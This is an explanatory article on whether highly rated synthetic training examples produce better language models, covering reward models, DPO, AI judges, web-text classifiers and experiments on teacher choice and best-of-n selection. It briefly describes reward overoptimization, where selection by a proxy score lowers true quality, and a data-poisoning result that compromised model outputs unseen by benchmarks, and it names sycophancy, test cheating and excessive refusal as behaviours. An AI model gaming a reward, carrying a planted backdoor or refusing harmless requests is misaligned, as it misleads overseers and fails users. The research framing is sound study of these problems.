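# Do higher-rated synthetic training examples produce better-behaved models?

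## How examples are rated, and how a rating is tested

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples that show how to answer a request. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that soon after the release of ChatGPT, ten thousand human-written examples could make a state-of-the-art dataset. Large datasets of synthetic examples, which a model wrote in whole or in part, now work best on most tasks. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student.

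Teacher models produce more text than anyone can read, and some of it is bad, so developers rate it. A rating is any score that a person or a program gives an example before training. Developers keep the highly rated examples, discard the rest and expect a better student model. The way to test that expectation is to train models.

### From teacher to student

Rejection sampling is a common version of the procedure. Developers choose a set of prompts and sample several answers to each. Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. A scoring model rates every answer, and the developers fine-tune the starting model on the highest-rated answer to each prompt. Practitioners call this selection step best-of-n, where n is the number of answers sampled per prompt.

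The same ratings can produce different training sets, depending on the selection rule. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one answer per prompt, while keeping the five best answers overall gives two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, where the best answer scored only 0.6. If hard prompts tend to get low scores, the overall rule removes hard prompts from the training set.

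Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to imitate the answers that are kept. It raises the probability of each token in an answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the student learns only from the answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses bad answers as well. Its raw material is the preference pair: one prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The loss for a pair is

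−log σ( β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the student gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the student before this training. The constant β controls how far training can move the student from the reference. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one grows relative to the reference model's. The formula doesn't require the chosen answer to become more likely, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often drop, with the rejected answer's dropping further. A high rating on the chosen answer is therefore a weaker guarantee of good behavior under DPO than under SFT, because the DPO student learns from the contrast between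 two answers.

### What each rating was built to measure

*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists many ways to filter training examples, including perplexity, influence estimates and scores from a prompted model. Most ratings in use follow one of a few designs.

A reward model converts comparisons into scores. Labellers, human or machine, see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that

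P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Developers modify a language model to output a single number, then train it on the recorded choices by minimising −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. An answer that scores 3 should then beat one that scores 1 in about 88% of comparisons, and so should an answer that scores 103 against one that scores 101, because only the difference matters. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute amount of value. When every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a 0.7 on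 one prompt is better than a 0.6 on another, but developers who keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts assume that it is.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent ties, tends to favour long answers, and combines all of an answer's qualities into one number. A safe but useless answer can therefore get the same score as a useful but risky one.

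An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading. For MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the instructions reproduced by Lambert tell the judge to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Other judges score one example at a time. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) used GPT-4o to score examples on five dimensions, including the precision of the instruction and the correctness, completeness and directness of the response. Both kinds of judge measure how well a text fits a description of good text, without considering the student model that will be trained on it.

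Judging every page of a web crawl with a large model would cost too much, so developers train a small classifier to copy the large model's grades. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web text, a large model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was trained to predict the grade. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how writing style affects this score. They had a model reword 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 or 7% of documents went from rejected to accepted. Machine rewording is not perfectly faithful, so changes in content may account for part of the rise, but the score, which is meant to measure educational value, also responded to style.

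Loss scores start from the student. *Max-perplexity* selection, as *DeGMatch* (2026) implements it, computes the average negative log-likelihood of an answer's T tokens under the untrained student,

−(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

and keeps the examples where it is highest. (Perplexity is the exponential of this average.) A high value means that the student finds the answer surprising. Perhaps the answer contains something the student has yet to learn, or perhaps it is garbled; the number is the same in both cases. Difficulty scores are close relatives, and some use a cheaper stand-in for the student. Superfiltering, which *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses as a point of comparison, estimates difficulty with a smaller model.

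Developers can often check mathematics and code for correctness by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the program against tests. Where no answer key exists, they can train an outcome reward model on answers already marked right or wrong and use its estimated probability of correctness. Lambert points out that the training labels reflect only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number is labeled correct.

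Data attribution methods try to estimate how a training example affects the trained model. Influence functions use gradients to do this, while datamodels do it by fitting a function that predicts a model's loss or output based on which examples were in its training set.

### Three things called quality

Wu (2026) notes in a survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs*, that data quality has no agreed definition. Most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. Some count diversity as part of quality, while others measure it separately. Separating three quantities removes much of the confusion. The first is how good an example looks, which a careful reader or a judge model can assess from the text alone. The second is the example's training effect, which is the change in the trained model that comes from including it. This effect is defined only for a particular student model, set of other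 examples and measured outcome. The third is the quality of the generating process, which is how good a student tends to become when trained on the data that a given teacher, prompt set and filter produce.

The answers that look best may not train the best student model. A capable teacher model presumably writes better-looking answers, but *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) found that neither a model's size nor its average score on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted how well it served as a teacher. The size comparison covered only nine models, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) had already reported that perplexity and difficulty scores poorly predicted which teacher's answers would train the best student.

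In *What is data quality?*, Sang Michael Xie argues that "quality" should describe the process that generates the data. Suppose every document on the web had a quality score, and a developer took the million highest-scoring documents. If the best document existed in a million copies, the dataset would be that one document repeated a million times. Removing duplicates would fix this case, but not the general problem that a score for one example doesn't reflect what else is in the set. Developers could instead score whole datasets by training a model on each and evaluating it. That score would reflect the dataset's composition, but it would also depend on which examples happened to be drawn, and it would ignore the fact that datasets of different sizes from the same source perform in predictable ways.

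So Xie moves up a level and takes the average over draws:

quality of process G at budget b = expected evaluation score of a model trained on a dataset drawn from G at b

The definition includes the budget because developers adapt the process to it, for instance by filtering more strictly when the budget allows less data. Quality also depends on the tasks, the model architecture, the optimizer and the compute, because the evaluation score depends on them. For example, data that is good for training a mathematics model may be poor for training a legal one.

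Xie offers a conceptual argument but no experiment. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) has some evidence that the composition of the training set matters in practice, though it did not reliably undermine the ratings. Its scores estimate the benefit of adding an example to a random pool, so they should become less reliable when all the other examples are top scorers too. In five instruction-tuning set-ups, a half-and-half mix of top-scoring and random examples did better than top scorers alone in three, and top scorers alone mostly did better in the other two.

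Xie's argument also doesn't make example ratings pointless, because a filter is part of the process. We can compare keeping a teacher's examples that score above a cut-off with discarding the same teacher's examples at random, and see which process produces the better student on average.

### A fair test

To test a rating for a given model, dataset and behaviour, researchers can compare students trained on the k highest-rated examples in a pool with students trained on k examples drawn at random from the same pool, called the random baseline. The rating has helped if the students trained on the highest-rated examples score better on the measured behaviour, averaged over repeated draws and training runs. A more demanding test trains students on several bands of the rating and checks whether behaviour improves from each band to the next higher one.

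Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple metrics in bands. They sorted the examples by each metric, cut the list into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. This took 48 runs across two models and two instruction datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN. The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity on held-out data. Alignment, a measure of how closely an answer's meaning matches its prompt, also looked like a good predictor on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle alignment bin beat the top one.

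The reason was that alignment was confounded with length ratio. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest length ratio fell in the top alignment bin; on FLAN, 49.2% fell in the middle bin. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples from FLAN and sorted the rest again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Much of alignment's apparent benefit had come from length ratio.

When examples are binned by length ratio, bins with equal total tokens have different numbers of answer tokens. SFT gets most of its signal from the answer, so the winning bin may just have supplied more training signal. The experiment also used one random seed, and an AI judge's scores for the models' answers overlapped heavily between bins.

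Holding the prompts fixed removes another confound, since a rating may otherwise just favour easy or popular subjects. The code that accompanies Lambert's book does this by comparing a run on the top-rated answer to each prompt with a run on a random answer to each prompt. It also compares the best answers overall with random answers overall. The runs should also have the same number of examples and the same number of tokens. When a rating favours long answers, the runs cannot match on both, and an honest comparison has to report results with each one matched. All the student models should start from the same checkpoint and use the same training recipe.

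In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) criticize studies for using widely differing numbers of examples and often omitting the most basic comparison, the model without fine-tuning. In their experiments, with 500 to 10,000 examples, random subsets often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially as the sets grew. In some settings, even the strongest method failed to improve on the model without fine-tuning.

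Chance affects both which data are drawn and how the model trains on them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measured the two effects separately for models pretrained on random draws from FineWeb-Edu. At 1.34 billion parameters, the average test score had a standard deviation of 0.26 points across draws and 0.41 across training seeds. At 3.33 billion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09. Three seeds for each is a small sample, but it shows that repeating only one of the two can understate the noise. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers* redrew 80,000 instructions from a pool of 100,000 and found that average performance varied by 2.89%. Any two such draws share at least 60,000 instructions, so independent draws might well differ by more. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) uses five random draws as its baseline, which gives a range of scores to compare with a selected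 set's score.

The grader that chose the training data should not also grade the outcome. If one judge model does both, a student model that has only learned the judge's preferences will look improved. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a test for a related bias. Three models each write a training set, one student trains on each set, and the same three models then judge the students in pairs. The bias shows up as an inflated win rate for the student trained on the judge's own data. Xie similarly advises holding back some evaluations that played no part in designing the data.

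### Skill and behaviour

A model's skill is how well it solves tasks, and its behaviour is whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, flatters the user (sycophancy) or cheats on tests. Either can change without the other. Wu cites an experiment in which poisoned text making up 0.001% of the training data reliably compromised a model's outputs while its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Because the poisoning was deliberate, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary filtering has such effects, but it shows that a benchmark can miss them entirely.

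Measures of skill can disagree with one another. In one of Nayak and colleagues' experiments, subsets chosen with a general-purpose text encoder led to better performance than subsets chosen with gradients on four of five tasks, but also to much higher loss on sample questions from those same tasks. Loss on a task is therefore an uncertain guide to performance on that task, and a mathematics score is a poor basis for conclusions about honesty.

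Most of the available evidence is about skill. Nayak and colleagues' five tasks test skills such as reasoning, coding and school mathematics, and Lambert says that researchers study preference training mainly by performance on specific skills, and seldom by how well a model matches particular values. Behaviours also need to be measured alongside each other, because a student model that refuses every request scores perfectly on refusing harmful ones. Its excessive refusals show up only when it is also tested on harmless requests.

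## Best-rated and worst-rated answers to the same prompts

If ratings predict how well answers work as training data, a student model trained on the best-rated answer to each prompt should outperform one trained on an ordinary answer, and one trained on the worst-rated answer should do worse than both. Xu, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in November 2024 in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, a retitled version of the teacher study mentioned above. The models were small and are now old, but few experiments test the question so directly.

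### Five answers from one teacher

The teacher was Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters. It wrote five answers to each of 100,000 synthetic instructions, with some randomness in word choice. Xu and colleagues scored every answer with ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, then put the highest-rated answers in one training set and the lowest-rated in another. For comparison, they also trained students on ordinary random samples and on "greedy" answers, for which the teacher always picks the most likely next token.

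The outcome was how well the student followed instructions on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult requests). In both, a GPT judge compares the student's answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. "Average performance" is the mean of that corrected rate and the Arena-Hard win rate.

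| Student | Training answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | best of 5 | 15.94 | 11.9 | 13.92 |
| | ordinary sample | 15.71 | 11.8 | 13.755 |
| | greedy | 16.13 | 11.0 | 13.565 |
| | worst of 5 | 13.02 | 11.0 | 12.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | best of 5 | 13.83 | 21.0 | 17.415 |
| | ordinary sample | 13.43 | 20.1 | 16.765 |
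| | greedy | 13.78 | 19.4 | 16.59 |
| | worst of 5 | 12.37 | 17.9 | 15.135 |

(The greedy scores in the Qwen rows match, digit for digit, those that Xu and colleagues list elsewhere for the base model Qwen2.5-3B, so the "Instruct" label is probably a slip.)

As expected, both student models scored highest when trained on the best-rated answers and lowest when trained on the worst-rated ones, but the worst-rated answers lowered scores much more than the best-rated answers raised them. Compared with training on ordinary answers, training Minitron on the best-rated answers raised its score by 0.165 points, while training it on the worst-rated answers lowered it by 1.745, more than ten times as much. Qwen's score rose by 0.65 with the best-rated answers and fell by 1.63 with the worst-rated ones.

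Judging by a rough estimate of noise, chance could easily produce the gain from the best-rated answers but would rarely produce the loss from the worst-rated ones. When Xu and colleagues redrew the instructions, as described earlier, Minitron's scores had a standard deviation of 0.375. That figure covers three scores, but average performance uses only two, for which the standard deviation is about 0.42. The difference between two runs should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.59. The gain from the best-rated answers is 0.3 of these standard deviations on Minitron and 1.1 on Qwen, while the loss from the worst-rated answers is 2.9 and 2.8. The estimate is rough because it comes from four runs on one student and the draws overlapped heavily, though the best-and-worst comparison kept the instructions fixed, which removed one source of noise. The two students also aren't independent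 evidence, since they presumably trained on the same answers.

So ArmoRM could pick out answers that made a student worse, but it is unclear whether it could find any that produced a better student than ordinary answers did.

This asymmetry could have several explanations. Perhaps the teacher usually answers well and occasionally fails. Suppose one answer in ten is a failure and the reward model always ranks failures below other answers. An ordinary sample then contains 10% failures, a worst-of-five set contains 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and a best-of-five set contains almost none. Selecting the worst answers therefore changes the failure rate about three times as much as selecting the best. Or perhaps the reward model easily identifies bad answers but can't distinguish good ones from very good ones. A third possibility is that it can distinguish them, but a small student learns the same from both.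 Xu and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations.

Length is a less likely explanation. If the worst-rated answers had only taught students to be brief, correcting for length should have shrunk the gap between students trained on ordinary answers and those trained on the worst. Instead, the correction widened the gap on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.15 to 2.69 points for Minitron, and the gap also grew for Qwen.

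### Twenty teachers

The main experiment in the same paper varied the teacher model instead of the answer. Nineteen open models from six families answered the same 100,000 instructions using greedy decoding, and Xu and colleagues trained five student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each teacher's answers. They tested a twentieth teacher, GPT-4, separately on one student.

Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family. The clearest case is Microsoft's Phi-3, where all five students scored higher, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, with answers from Phi-3-small (7 billion parameters) than with answers from Phi-3-medium (14 billion). Gemma-2-9b-it beat the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five students. Llama-3.1-70B also beat Llama-3.1-405B on four of five, but never by more than about 0.7 points, so that comparison is weak. However, Qwen2.5-72B,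 the largest of its family, was one of the two best teachers overall. When Xu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student, the 70B Llama again beat the 405B, but the larger Gemma beat the smaller one. A teacher's size is therefore a poor guide to how well it teaches, but these results don't establish that smaller teachers are better.

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice among one teacher's answers. Minitron's average performance ranged from 1.5 with the weakest teacher to 15.0 with the strongest. Training on the worst-rated of Gemma-2-9b-it's five answers to each prompt still gave a score of 12.01, higher than training on the greedy answers of 16 of the other 18 open teachers, including the 405B Llama (7.7). Someone building a dataset like this one would have gained much more from trying a few teachers than from rating one teacher's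 answers.

GPT-4 did badly as a teacher. On a different set of 100,000 instructions, Minitron scored 5.72 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.15 when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the evaluating models rated Minitron lower as a result. If so, these benchmarks partly measured how closely a teacher's style matched the style that the evaluating models rated highly.

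Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by compatibility, comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. Some of the evidence fits. Gemma-2-2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version, and so did Qwen2.5-3B. To put a number on the idea they proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward, or CAR:

CAR(D, θ) = r(D) / (1 + β · L(D, θ))

Here r(D) is the average reward-model score of the answers in dataset D, and L(D, θ) is the average loss of the untrained student θ on those answers. A higher loss lowers the overall score, and the constant β, set to 3, controls by how much.

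They tested CAR by using it to rank the 19 open teachers for each student without training, then comparing that ranking with the one that training produced. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the five students, the correlation was 0.889 for CAR and 0.871 for plain average reward from the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reached 0.804, and ArmoRM only 0.566.

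Plain ratings did better in these figures than the paper's text suggests when it calls existing metrics inadequate. A rank correlation of 0.87 is a strong result for a score that ignores the student. Difficulty also did better than the text implies, with a correlation of 0.837. It was measured as the ratio of an answer's perplexity with the instruction to its perplexity without it, computed by the student itself. Raw perplexity did fail, at 0.432 with the student and 0.112 with GPT-2. Adding the compatibility term raised the best reward model's correlation by 0.018. With the smaller Skywork model, CAR's mean correlation was 0.798, slightly below that of the model's plain score, because a loss on one student outweighed small gains on three others.

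CAR is also flawed in principle, because adding a constant to every reward score can change its rankings even though only the differences between scores carry meaning. For example, if two datasets have average rewards of 10 and 12 and student losses of 0.5 and 1.0, CAR with β = 3 gives them 4 and 3, so the lower-reward dataset ranks first. Subtracting 9 from both rewards keeps the difference between them the same, but CAR then gives 0.4 and 0.75, so the higher-reward dataset ranks first.

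The first experiment used ArmoRM to choose the best and worst answers, but ArmoRM was the weakest of the three reward models at ranking teachers. Training on the best of five answers might have helped more with a better reward model. However, ranking teachers is a different task from ranking one teacher's answers, and the teachers differed from one another much more than one teacher's answers did.

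### What harder selection does

Selecting from five answers per prompt is mild selection. Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30, which makes the selection stronger. How much larger a gain should we expect from that?

Suppose that rating and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. An answer rated z then has an expected quality of r·z, so for best-of-n

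expected gain in quality = r · E[largest of n standard normal draws]

The expected largest of n draws is 1.16 for n = 5, 1.54 for n = 10, 2.04 for n = 30 and 2.51 for n = 100. With r = 0.5, the best of five answers is 0.58 standard deviations better than an ordinary one, and the best of a hundred is 1.25 better. Sampling twenty times as many answers gives a little over twice the gain. Doubling r would increase the gain almost as much without sampling more answers.

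The model predicts that the worst of five answers should be as far below an ordinary one as the best is above it. The student models trained by Xu and colleagues didn't show this symmetry, so either answer quality isn't normally distributed or a student's score isn't proportional to the quality of its training answers. The model also predicts that stricter selection always helps a little if r is positive.

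Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that selecting answers by a reward model's score can do harm. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they selected answers by the proxy's score and scored them with the gold model.

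They measured the strength of selection by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the distribution the model started with. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms this gives 0.81 at n = 5, 3.6 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

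R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. (This β has nothing to do with CAR's.) The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting point at d = α/β. To see what this can mean in practice, take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best of 5 then scores 0.70, and the peak of 1.0 comes at about n = 150. The best of 60,000 scores 0.66, slightly worse than the best of 5.

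Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so they were testing a prediction rather than describing results they already had. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model towards high proxy scores, gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula, d(α − β log d). The proxy score kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement.

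Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than independent noise in the ratings must make the gold score fall, such as errors that grow among unusual answers, where the proxy had few training examples. If the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance.

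These curves are limited evidence about training data for two reasons. The gold standard was a reward model, so the experiment shows how one model's scores differ from another's, not from people's judgments. Also, nobody trained a student on the winning answers in the best-of-n runs. A student that imitated them perfectly would match their gold score, but real students imitate imperfectly. Over-optimisation probably doesn't explain the small gain from the best-rated answers, because selection at n = 5 is so mild.

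DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, show a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. Correcting the training objective for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues left open how the number of comparisons sets the safe amount of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply an answer. They treat each possible answer as an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method of using M comparisons within a KL budget of K can gain more than

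σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Two limits apply, and the lower one binds. Selecting harder raises K, but once K passes the logarithm of the number of comparisons there is nothing left to gain, and over-optimisation becomes a risk. They checked the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

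The ceiling on the gain rises slowly with more data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles log M and raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. Because KL for best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the number of answers worth sampling per prompt can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Accurate reward models and the models they produce

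These results suggest using a more accurate reward model. Developers usually judge accuracy by a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, but scores on these benchmarks are only loosely related to how well the trained model performs.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced such a benchmark and also used reward models to train language models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Six of the reward models came from the same model family as the policy (the model under training) and were trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. The reward model that scored 68.7 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 59.8, while one that scored 60.0 produced a policy that scored 60.1. Best-of-n results, which ranged from 51.2 to 53.8, didn't follow the benchmark order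 either. Reward models that came from a different family than the policy, or were trained on different prompts, could do well on both the benchmark and best-of-n but lagged in PPO. A reward model that is good at choosing among finished answers may therefore work poorly for training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, but policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO, also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that orders every answer correctly but scores them all between 0.500 and 0.501 has perfect accuracy, yet it gives the policy almost no signal to learn from. The paper proves that when the scores of the policy's own answers vary little, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly. Since the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one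 policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, different starting policies need different reward models.

The scaling half of this argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but the dependence on the policy still matters. A reward model that correctly ranks answers from many different models may rank five similar answers from one teacher hardly better than chance, and a benchmark that mixes answers from different models wouldn't reveal this.

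The link looks even weaker where preferences differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmark rankings of reward models with the models' performance in use. For two existing sets of personalised preferences, the rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.09. The paper's own benchmark reached 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO, which still leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

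### Later tests on synthetic data

A low rating can be a reason to train on a prompt. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a student model answer a pool of seed questions and a reward model score its answers. They took the 1,000 seeds with the lowest scores and had a teacher model, usually GPT-4o, write and answer a new question similar to each one. They then retrained the student from scratch on all the synthetic examples so far and repeated the cycle. As a baseline, they chose seeds at random.

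The four tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Choosing low-reward seeds often beat choosing at random. Choosing the seeds on which the student was least certain, measured by its loss on its own answers, worked best overall and needed no reward model. Random selection needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best method on each task. An AI judge that compared the student's answers with the teacher's did somewhat worse than the student's own loss and cost far more to run.

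This is consistent with the harm from worst-rated answers, because the student never imitates its own bad answer. The low score marks a topic where the student is weak, and the teacher supplies a good answer on that topic. Selection worked less well when Kessler and colleagues scored the reference answers in the seed data instead of the student's attempts.

Individual synthetic examples matched their seeds only loosely in difficulty, but whole batches matched them closely, so choosing hard seeds produced hard training sets. On the Game of 24, low-reward selection did worse than random selection. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so a low score partly reflected a short answer. Low-reward selection still picked out questions that the student tended to get wrong, but that wasn't enough to make them good training material.

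How much a filter can add also depends on how good the teacher is. CuratorKIT, a software library from Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), applies three filters to synthetic question-and-answer pairs. The first removes near-duplicates. The second uses an AI judge to check whether the source passage supports the answer. The third scores the answer against a rubric of helpfulness and similar qualities, without using the source. The companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), tested the source check and the rubric. Three teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote pairs from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and the same 4-billion-parameter student was then trained on each version of the data. The main outcome was ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the student's wording and a reference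 answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

Applying both filters raised ROUGE-L from 0.523 to 0.539 with the smallest teacher, but by only 0.003 with the two larger teachers. Replacing the smallest teacher with the largest, without filtering, raised it by 0.051. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that many of the differences between filters could be noise on a test of 1,400 questions. The small gains are still striking because they had deliberately planted faults, such as answers that contradict the source, in about a fifth of the samples. If the unfiltered sets contained a proportionate share of these faults, removing many of them barely helped students trained with the larger teachers. However, with about 3,000 training examples per set, there may have been too little data for the difference to show.

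With the largest teacher, the rubric filter on its own lowered the score from 0.573 to 0.567, a difference that may also be noise. The filter was a bad check on truthfulness. On a separate benchmark of human-labeled dialogue, it passed only 14 to 45% of the answers that were faithful to their source, and stronger judges rejected more of these faithful answers. On the synthetic data, the two filters mostly rejected different examples.

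Faithfulness to a source is the closest these experiments come to measuring behaviour rather than skill. The students' faithfulness, measured by the similarity between an answer and its source passage, rose from 0.854 to 0.861 with the smallest teacher and by 0.003 or less with the others. A fluent answer that gets one fact wrong would still score well on this measure.

The dataset can matter as much as the teacher. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter AI judge built from 16 public datasets. Its developers suspected that four of the largest were of uneven quality, so they scored the examples in them with ArmoRM. For each of the four, they trained students on filtered examples and on the same number of random ones, for instance 20,000 of each, and compared how well the students judged answers. Filtering helped a good deal on some datasets and less on others. The developers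 used trial runs to set a separate threshold for each dataset and to decide whether to include it in the final mix.

Trial runs take a lot of compute when there are dozens of candidate datasets. In *SYNQUE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) asked whether an easily computed score could rank whole synthetic datasets instead, using only a small sample of real inputs without correct answers. Most of their scores compare the synthetic dataset with the real sample rather than rating individual examples. One of them, MAUVE, penalises a dataset for containing unrealistic text and for lacking kinds of text that occur in real data. This is close to Xie's advice to judge the process rather than the example.

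The approach worked for translating questions into database queries. For a database about mobile apps, student models averaged 30.4% across all the candidate datasets and 38.4% across the three that MAUVE ranked highest. Over three databases, the average rose from 37.8% to 43.8%. The different scores had moderate rank correlations with student performance, between 0.31 and 0.55. Fine-tuning a model on each dataset and measuring its perplexity on the real questions took more computation and did worse, with an average correlation of −0.11.

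The scores were sensitive to the sample of real inputs. MAUVE's average correlation was 0.23 with 25 real questions and 0.67 with 50. The scores also did not transfer well between tasks. On image classification, most had correlations near or below zero, and results varied widely between groups of image classes. On web navigation, where a model must click through sites to complete a task, no score correlated above 0.15, and choosing the top three datasets raised the success rate from 25.8% to at most 26.5%.

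## Choosing web text: quality classifiers, pruning and datamodels

Developers rate web pages as well as answers, because a web crawl contains far more text than most models need for pretraining, and much of it is spam or broken formatting. Researchers can test these ratings unusually well, because they can train many small models from scratch on different selections of pages and compare them with a model trained on a random selection.

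The results seem to conflict. In January 2024, one group found that choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia and books did no better than choosing at random. That June, another group used a simple classifier to build a dataset that trained better models than earlier public ones. Differences in what each classifier had learned to recognise explain much of the disagreement. Almost all the outcomes measured here are skills, such as answering trivia questions or finishing a passage, so they show little about whether better-rated web text makes a model more honest or less prone to flattery.

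### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct way to measure what a training example does is to leave it out. Researchers train one model on the full set S and another on S without the example z, then compare their losses on a target question x:

leave-one-out effect of z = loss(x; trained on S without z) − loss(x; trained on S)

A positive value means z helped, since the loss rises when z is removed. Training is partly random and one example among millions changes very little, so each value should be an average over several runs. Computing the values for a pool of 200 million pieces of text would take at least 200 million training runs.

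Influence functions estimate the same quantity from a single trained model. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the summed loss on all the examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero. Without z, the remaining gradients add up to −∇loss(z), so θ* is no longer the minimum. A single Newton step, which treats the summed loss as a bowl whose curvature is the matrix H, moves the parameters to about

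θ* + H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

and changes the loss on the target by about

∇loss(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

An example scores highly if training on it pushes the parameters in a direction that also lowers the target's loss.

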